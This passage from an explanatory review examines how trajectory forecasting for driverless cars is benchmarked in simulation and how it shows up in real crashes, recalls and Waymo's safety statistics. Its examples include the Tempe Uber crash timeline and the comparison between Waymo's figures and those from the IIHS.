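One exception is SafeDrive, which had the best scores on all the safety components and ranked third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues say it was too cautious and lost points in the simulator for driving too slowly. That explanation doesn't quite fit, because their driving scores come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately. Timeouts could still have contributed, and so could luck, since the same system's score varies by about 5 points between runs.

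*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, gives a clearer example of the trade-off. In the simulator, two planners' driving scores differed by only 0.02, but one earned its score by driving more aggressively and the other by committing fewer infractions. Replay couldn't have shown this, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

Open-loop tests only partly predict closed-loop driving for newer systems too. For driving systems built on vision-language models, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports a rank correlation with closed-loop driving of 0.66 for tests of basic perception, 0.60 for understanding the whole scene and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (October 2026) reports that open- and closed-loop results still often differ widely, citing planners that did well on recordings but collided when other road users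 interacted with them.

### Waymo's result: within one family, the link holds

Baniodeh and colleagues found the opposite at Waymo. They took their series of forecasting models, which differ in size and training computation, gave each one a route to follow, and let it drive in closed loop. The models with lower open-loop loss also had fewer failures. As Wang, Jiang and colleagues summarise the result, failures follow a power law:

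failures = *a* × *C*^*b* + *K*

where *C* is the training computation and *b* is negative, so failures fall towards a floor, *K*, that more computation doesn't remove.

Baniodeh and colleagues point out that the studies that found no link had compared different kinds of model, which is probably a large part of why they found none. When only the amount of training changes, a lower loss usually means the model has improved at many things, including those that matter for driving. But models of different designs can have the same average error and still make quite different mistakes, or take very different amounts of time to run.

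Two other differences matter. Waymo's loss is cross-entropy, which depends on the model's probabilities, while displacement error depends only on distances. Waymo also used the forecaster itself as the driver. A model that forecasts human driving better should imitate it better, but this setup doesn't test whether a separate planner would make good use of the forecasts.

Open-loop loss seems to be a good guide for an engineer choosing between two sizes of the same model, but a leaderboard of displacement errors is a poor guide for choosing between published forecasters with different designs.

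### Scoring simulated road users

All closed-loop tests need other road users who react. Popular simulators such as SUMO and CARLA have mostly used simple rules or replayed recordings to control them, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. A rule can keep a simulated car a safe distance behind the one in front, but real drivers vary much more than such rules allow. In Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, entrants try to build simulated road users that behave like those in recordings of real traffic.

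An entry receives about one second of a recorded scene and must simulate 32 joint futures, each covering the next 8 s for up to 128 road users. The organisers compare these futures with the real outcome on at least nine features. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration), three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and two describe position relative to the road (leaving it and distance to its edge).

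For each feature, the 32 futures form a histogram, and the score depends on the share of futures in the same bin as the recorded value. Suppose 20 of the 32 futures have a car doing 8 to 9 m/s after four seconds, and the recorded car was doing 8.5 m/s. The likelihood for speed is roughly 20/32, or 0.63. An entry that made all 32 futures alike would score close to 1 when it was right and close to 0 when it was wrong, so the best strategy is to match the real spread of behaviour. The final realism score is a weighted average between 0 and 1, with extra weight on collisions and leaving the road.

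Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list results from the 2025 challenge:

| Simulated road users | Realism score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.399 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 |
| TrajTok | 0.785 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.786 |
| The recording itself | 0.833 |

Even the recording scores only 0.833, so the leading entries are closer to the top than they appear. Scores from different years aren't comparable because the organisers have changed the calculation. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO's rules scored 0.653, but on the 2024 version, so that figure can't go in the table.

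Comparing scores from different papers needs similar care, because the same method's score can vary. CATK's realism score is 0.7687 in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, 0.7647 in another 2026 paper and 0.755 in a third. Those differences are far larger than the 0.0003 between SMART-R1 and TrajTok.

### More realistic drivers that crash more

A high realism score doesn't guarantee that simulated drivers are careful. Suppose the recorded car didn't crash, but 3 of its 32 simulated futures contain a collision. The collision likelihood is still about 29/32, or 0.91, although a driver who crashed on one trip out of ten would be dangerous.

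Cornelisse and colleagues showed in June 2026 that realism and safety can fail to go together. They used self-play, in which copies of one model control all the road users in a simulator and learn by trial and error. Each copy gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. Training covered about 63 years of simulated driving. Self-play alone tends to produce strange driving, because copies of the same model can converge on conventions that no human follows. In some versions, the researchers therefore added a penalty for departing too far from a small model trained to imitate as little as 30 minutes of human driving.

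They compared these drivers with an imitation model, SMART with CATK training, which had learned from 52 days of human driving. All the models drove in 10,000 Waymo scenes that none of them had trained on.

| Model | Human driving used | Realism score | Collisions it caused among replayed humans | Collisions among copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
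| Self-play with a human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The most realistic model caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored self-play model. The least realistic model caused the most, however, so realism still has some value as a guide to safety. Self-play alone produced hurried drivers. They finished in 3.8 s on average, compared with 6.4 s for the anchored drivers, and about 23% of their collisions involved a change of speed above 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 2% for the anchored drivers.

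The collision rates depend on the test, so they don't estimate how often these drivers would crash on a real road. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored drivers caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. The imitation model also left the road in more than half of the runs where it drove among copies of itself, whereas another team found that only about 2.5% of road users did so with a closely related model. The two teams must have counted differently, or one set-up suited the model badly.

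*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) traces some bad simulated driving to the recordings used for training. If a driver ahead brakes for an obstacle hidden behind a lorry, the recording shows the braking but not the obstacle, so a model trained on it may learn to stop for no reason.

To fix this, they ran the simulator many times, labelled the moments when road users crashed, left the road or broke traffic rules, and trained a second network to predict these moments. That network then guides the simulator away from them. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.7647 to 0.7189.

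Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the score fell because it rewards copying recordings, including their unexplained stops. This may be partly right, but their figures suggest another cause. With steering, the closest of the 32 futures had an average error of 3.34 m, up from 1.99 m, although the average error across all the futures fell slightly, from 3.88 m to 3.55 m. The best future was then hardly better than the average one, so the futures must have been nearly the same. The steering seems to have made the simulated people more careful but also much more alike, so a car tested among them would meet fewer surprises.

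Simulated people should crash as little as possible when they are used as drivers, but when they are used to test a driverless car, they should make mistakes about as often as real people do in the same situations. If they are too careful, the car will look safer than it is. If they are too clumsy, engineers may spend months making the car cope with things that nobody does.

### Simulated people are forecasts too

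A simulated pedestrian who reacts to a car is a forecast of how a real one would react. The models that lead the Sim Agents Challenge are closely related to the forecasting models that run in the car, and both have often been trained on the same recordings. If both get the same behaviour wrong, a simulation won't reveal the error.

Suppose that 1% of pedestrians at a certain kind of crossing step out in front of a car that isn't slowing, but the rate in the recordings is only 0.1%, because human drivers usually slow for the ones who look ready to go. A forecaster trained on those recordings will predict 0.1%, and simulated pedestrians trained on the same data will step out 0.1% of the time. The forecaster is then perfectly calibrated in simulation, although it underestimates the risk on the street tenfold.

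Yadav and Meisen trained their car among simulated neighbours that reacted to it, but tested it among replayed ones, because results from a test with reacting neighbours would depend on the accuracy of the model controlling them as well as the car's ability. Training among reacting neighbours helped most early on, cutting collisions in the first second by more than 23%. Between four and six seconds, training among replayed neighbours worked better, perhaps because the simulated ones had drifted or become too passive. Training on a mixture of the two did best at most settings.

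Both kinds of partner bias the results. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained drivers directly against replayed humans, the drivers caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of runs with those humans, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of runs with copies of themselves, because they had adapted to partners who never respond. Drivers trained by self-play have an advantage with copies of themselves, since they have spent decades of simulated time learning one another's habits. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't know how well results with either kind of partner carry over to real roads.

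More recordings won't fully solve this, because they don't separate how people respond to a car from how its driver responds to them. Laboratory experiments with two live participants can separate the two. A robotaxi company could get further evidence by randomly varying, within safe limits, how early its cars slow for a crossing, and then checking whether simulated pedestrians respond to the difference as real ones do.

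## Driverless cars on public roads: video studies, crash reports and safety statistics

On public roads, people's reactions to a driverless car are real, not simulated or scripted. But nobody controls the conditions, and outsiders rarely see the car's forecasts. Videos show misunderstandings between people and driverless cars, but not how often they happen. Crash investigators sometimes publish the car's forecasts, but only for a handful of bad crashes. Safety statistics cover hundreds of millions of miles, but they reflect everything the car does, not just its forecasting.

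### Stopping that other people misread

*The Halting problem* (Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, 2023) is a study of YouTube videos of Waymo's cars and of Teslas running the "Full Self-Driving" software, which needs a human supervisor, so the Teslas weren't driverless. The researchers used 18 hours of footage from 70 videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023), and studied individual encounters closely instead of counting events. Some cars didn't yield when they should have, and others didn't go when somebody had yielded to them.

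Both failures can happen even when everyone behaves reasonably. Suppose a car's forecaster gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 30% chance of stepping out, so the planner slows the car. She takes this as an offer to let her cross, since human drivers slow down for that reason, and she can't tell from the car's movement that it slowed only because its forecast was uncertain. She hesitates for a second to make sure. Because she is standing still, the forecaster lowers the chance that she will cross, and the car speeds up just as she steps out. The car then brakes hard.

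Creeping, which human drivers use at four-way stops to claim the next turn, causes the same trouble. If a driverless car creeps only to give its sensors a better view, a driver who gives way to it will wait for a car that isn't ready to go.

Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, argues that these cars seem to stop dead by default when they meet a problem, which can block the traffic around them. Human drivers combine movements to make and accept offers, show urgency or make a request, which a car that halts can't do. Brown's group was still working on the problem in 2026, when he described driving slowly or quickly to show intentions as a fundamental skill that computers struggle with (Stockholm University, *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*).

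The videos are good evidence that the misunderstandings happen, but they can't show how common they are, because people are more likely to upload a strange ride than a dull one. The researchers also had no access to the cars' software, so they couldn't tell whether a car that failed to accept an offer had forecast the other driver wrongly, or had forecast correctly and been programmed to wait anyway.

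In 2019, Ruth Madigan and colleagues analysed 22 hours of video of small, slow automated shuttles on trial on simple routes in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Pedestrians and cyclists left the shuttles plenty of room where the street was wide enough, but on narrow streets some cyclists rode close alongside instead of waiting for the shuttle to pass. A vehicle that stops whenever someone comes near will therefore stop most often on narrow streets, where it is most in the way. Women and older people also tended to be more careful around the shuttles than men and younger people, so a forecaster that treats all cyclists alike will be too cautious about some and not cautious enough about others.

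### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars used to be known for their politeness. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that always let the other driver go first when both reached a stop sign together. One passenger was stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. Millard-Ball's argument implies roughly this kind of delay for a car that always yields, although here nobody was exploiting the car.

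Waymo has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Some of the changes deal with conflicting rules. For example, drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as most people would.

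Other changes are harder to defend as common sense. Bindley reports that one Waymo set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Another startled a man on a crosswalk by accelerating as soon as he had cleared the front of the car. It had presumably predicted, correctly, that he would keep walking. Many human drivers also pull away that soon, but he had expected a Waymo to wait. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't ticket it because California law at the time didn't let them cite a car without a driver.

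Waymo's crash figures show no sign that assertive driving has led to more serious injuries. When Bindley wrote, Waymo was reporting 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 100 million miles. By June 2026 the figure was 95% over 271 million miles. About 63% of those miles came after the first 100 million, so a large rise in serious crashes would have lowered the percentage. But the 95% figure is based on only about three serious crashes, and Waymo pools all its software versions, so a modest change in either direction would not show.

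The same figures also leave out incidents that frighten people but cause no crash. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell over on a crosswalk in San Francisco's Noe Valley as a Waymo was pulling away from a stop sign. Her father pushed her stroller between the car and the child, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the car had lit up a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to see whether it would stop. Waymo says the car had already stopped before he moved the stroller.

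Both accounts could be honest. If the car was travelling at 10 km/h, a computer that reacted within half a second could stop it in about 2 m, but the father had no way to know that. Pedestrians also have to predict what the car will do, and after a year of bolder driving they have less reason to assume it will always wait for them.

### Tempe, second by second

Crash investigators, unlike video researchers, can obtain the car's own log of its forecasts. The fullest public example comes from the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was testing its driving software on a Volvo SUV with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency, so the car wasn't driverless in the sense used here. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) at night, on a dry road with street lighting. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road,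 away from any crosswalk.

The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it forecast she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast; not in the car's path |
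| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors on Uber's car detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her correctly because Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

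Uber's software used an object's category to predict its path. It gave most objects a typical goal, so it forecast that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it combined this goal with the object's past positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time the software changed the pedestrian's category, it also discarded her past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

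A forecast that assumed she would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, however the system classified her, would probably have done better. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 7.8 m in 5.6 s, more than two lanes, so this forecast could have put her in the car's lane seconds earlier.

A correct forecast 2.5 s before the impact would still have left the car enough room to stop. The car was then about 50 m away, and the software forecast that the woman would travel along the next lane. Uber limited the software to braking at 7 m/s² and to taking at least 1.4 s to reach that rate, so the car needed about 42 m to stop.

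The forecast was finally right 1.2 s before impact, but avoiding the woman would by then have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The software therefore held off braking for one second, as designed. During that second it was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator. When the second was up, the car still couldn't avoid a collision within Uber's limits, so the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), having slowed slightly for a right turn further along the route. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit her at about 30 km/h.

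Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. Unreliable forecasts kept the system from recognizing the danger to the pedestrian for four seconds, and they had also led engineers to delay the car's response once it did.

The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off, might have prevented the death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17 of them the braking system avoided her, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to under 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a system that begins to brake 1.4 s before impact needs to predict movement only a very short time ahead.

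The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, not the software. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when it can't avoid a crash.

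### Recalls that blame a forecast

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars has to file a recall notice, even if a software update can fix it. Companies have occasionally identified the defect as a fault in how the car forecasts what other road users will do.

On 23 March 2023, a car with nobody at the wheel, operated by General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible middle. The Truth About Cars' *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash* reproduces the company's explanation. The car's software identified both sections as the bus pulled out from its stop, but once the bus was in the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept forecasting the bus's movement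 from the predicted movement of the hidden front section, which it predicted would keep going. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late.

The sensing was adequate, since the back of the bus was right in front of the car. The planner seems to have acted sensibly on the forecast it received. The error was in the forecast, which gave more weight to a guess about the hidden part of the bus than to the visible part, which was slowing down. Cruise updated the software on all affected cars two days later and reported that the fault had caused no other collisions (Cruise, 2023).

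On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix, with the pickup at an angle and partly across another lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes the safety risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's future motion. Vehicles normally travel roughly the way they point, but the pickup moved in a different direction from the one it faced throughout the tow. The recall covered 444 vehicles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2024), which regulates vehicle safety.

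Here too the cars detected the object but misjudged where it would go. The second collision shows that the first wasn't just unlucky timing, because the same software made the same mistake when it met the same strange scene. If a human driver had misjudged the truck, the next driver would probably not have misjudged it in the same way. When a whole fleet runs one forecaster, every car shares its errors, but a single update corrects all of them.

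In Cruise's worst crash, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her. No forecasting system could reasonably have predicted several seconds ahead that another car would throw someone into the lane. The company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. The failure that led to the recall came after the impact, when the car moved off again and dragged the woman underneath it.

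### Crashes and near misses in 2026

Forecasting played little part in some of the year's most serious crashes. On 26 July 2026, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises Waymo's report to NHTSA, which lists a serious injury to the pedestrian and alleged injuries to two people riding in the Waymo. ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that police said the pedestrian was critically injured. A car that swerves out of its lane after a collision gives oncoming cars very little time to react, whatever forecasting system they use.

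Driverless cars also get hit from behind when they stop. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports Waymo's account that a driver ran into the back of one of its cars in August 2026 while it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. Maxwell, summarising a CBS report, describes an empty Waymo that suddenly stopped in the middle of the street and set off a chain reaction among three human-driven vehicles.

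The Waymo may have predicted the pedestrian correctly. The driver behind made the wrong forecast, but a car can make such errors less likely by forecasting sooner. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, the second follows one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react before braking at 7 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 13.8 m. The driver behind then has 27.7 m in which to stop but needs 34.6 m, so they collide. If the front car brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver behind has about 62 m. A forecast a few seconds earlier would therefore have protected the people behind as well as the pedestrian.

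The NTSB reported that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes.

In another 2026 case, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. If the NTSB publishes a timeline like the one for Tempe, it should show whether the car forecast that the child might run out.

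In November 2026, a Waymo tried to get round California highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the vehicles behind them. Woodard (2026) includes a video of the incident in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving across the country. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company also recalled its software over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic.

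Nobody outside Waymo knows which part of the software failed. But the car could have forecast the patrol cars' paths to within a few centimetres and still made this mistake, because a patrol car moving slowly across the lanes leaves gaps, and a planner that looks only for free space will drive into one. The car also needed to infer what the officers wanted the drivers behind them to do, which a forecast path doesn't include. Benchmarks that measure displacement error would give such a forecast a near-perfect score.

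More cases like this are likely as Waymo expands. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that the company was putting cars into 15 American cities, where they kept encountering situations they had not been prepared for.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Individual crashes can't show whether driverless cars are safer than people, because human drivers crash too. Waymo regularly updates a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in the same places at 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Over that distance, the difference is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

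Waymo gets its own crash counts from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated vehicles. For the human baseline, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and government estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They count only passenger vehicles, and they leave out freeways because their comparison covers only ordinary streets. They then make two adjustments.

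The first corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers raise the human rate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The other adjustment is for location. Crashes are more common in dense city centres, where robotaxis do much of their driving, so the researchers weight each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there. The weighting has a large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the Phoenix figure.

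The table shows injury crashes by type.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | −97% |

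The pedestrian row is the most relevant to forecasting. It records only seven crashes, and chance alone could have produced anything from about three to 14, but even 14 would be 85% fewer than expected. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, compared with a sixth of the human total, which fits the accounts of cars that stop when drivers behind don't expect it. Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes was still about half that of human drivers.

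### Who checked the numbers

Waymo's staff did this analysis and published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Anyone can download the crash list and the mileage and repeat the calculations, but they still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures. Waymo reports these voluntarily, and other robotaxi companies mostly don't report theirs.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by removing trivial crashes from the robotaxi count, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count. They read the written account of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads involving automated cars from several companies, they answered yes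 or maybe for only 159.

Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Because the numbers are small, the true reduction could be between 60% and 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less common.

That is almost identical to Waymo's 82%, but the agreement is partly luck, because two differences nearly cancel. Waymo counts any crash in which someone alleges an injury, so its own rate (0.67) is more than twice the one Teoh and colleagues found (0.28). Its human baseline is also about two and a half times theirs (3.77 against 1.49).

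In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the rates in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues work out to 76% fewer. That study compared Waymo with the whole urban area, including quieter streets where Waymo's cars seldom went, so its baseline probably makes human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses. Waymo's baseline depends on the company's own model of how crash risk varies by location. For all reportable crashes, including those without injuries, the IIHS study found only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but that result is based on two crashes.

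The IIHS study provides much weaker evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, who are the hardest to forecast, because it found only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', with a plausible range from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times the miles, so they are better evidence for these two groups.

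Critics have raised several further objections:

- **Empty cars.** Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less common. This is a good answer for most of the gap.
- **The comparison group.** The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for asking what happens when robotaxis replace today's driving, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars beat a sober driver who is paying attention.
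- **Easy roads.** As Quartz (2026) notes, the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The published comparison also leaves out freeways.
- **Deaths.** Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a separate figure. At the rate Teoh and colleagues give for human drivers, 271 million miles would produce about six involvements in fatal crashes, and with so few expected, one or two more or fewer would change the result a lot.
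- **Harm without contact.** Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, since police records omit vehicles that nobody hit. If a Waymo brakes and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count. Nor do blocked junctions, or the Waymo that The Verge Today describes as holding up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

The last objection matters most for forecasting, because much of the harm caused by hesitation happens without a collision. The figures for human drivers have the same gap, but human drivers rarely stop dead in a junction because they can't tell what someone else is going to do.

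The IIHS also doubts that checks like its own can continue. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read every account, many of which had passages blacked out. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, saying that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### How a car with imperfect forecasts can crash less

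When the best published forecasters predict a road user's most likely position six seconds ahead, they are off by several metres, and Waymo's recalls show that its forecasts sometimes fail. Yet its cars hit far fewer people than human drivers do, mostly for reasons other than forecasting.

Quick reactions can replace some forecasting. If a computer has the brakes working within 0.5 s and a human driver takes 1.5 s, the computer saves as much stopping distance as the human would with a correct forecast one second ahead. The computer has this advantage even when its forecast is useless.

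Driving more slowly also helps. With the computer's reaction time, a car stops in about 14 m from 40 km/h, compared with 21 m from 50 km/h. A planner that slows even for events with a 5% chance will do so unnecessarily 19 times out of 20, losing a second or two each time. Including unlikely crossings in a forecast doesn't improve its displacement error, but it lets the planner accept these short delays to reduce the risk of a collision.

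The sensors cover every direction all the time, while human drivers can be distracted. The NTSB found that the operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. Many human crashes also begin with someone not looking, and forecasting skill can't help a driver who hasn't seen the other car. The sensors' constant coverage is probably why Waymo's advantage is so large at junctions, where a driver has to watch several directions. The 96% reduction there is therefore weak evidence of good forecasting.

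Waymo's cars also get help from people. Other road users predict what the cars will do and leave them room, much as pedestrians and cyclists did with the shuttles. When the software can't interpret a scene, the car can send a request for help to Waymo's remote staff. This makes up for some of what the software doesn't understand, but the car is usually stopped and blocking someone in the meantime.

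Of the 64 Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 28 were stationary. The researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 cases. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. A driverless car can keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it when a forecast is wrong, but it has much less control over what the driver behind expects.

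These protections weaken as speed rises. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 75 m and 4.7 s to stop, nearly twice the time it needs at 50 km/h. The half-second reaction is a much smaller part of the stopping time, and stopping in a freeway lane is itself dangerous. A freeway car therefore relies more on correct forecasts several seconds ahead. The published safety comparison contains no freeway miles.
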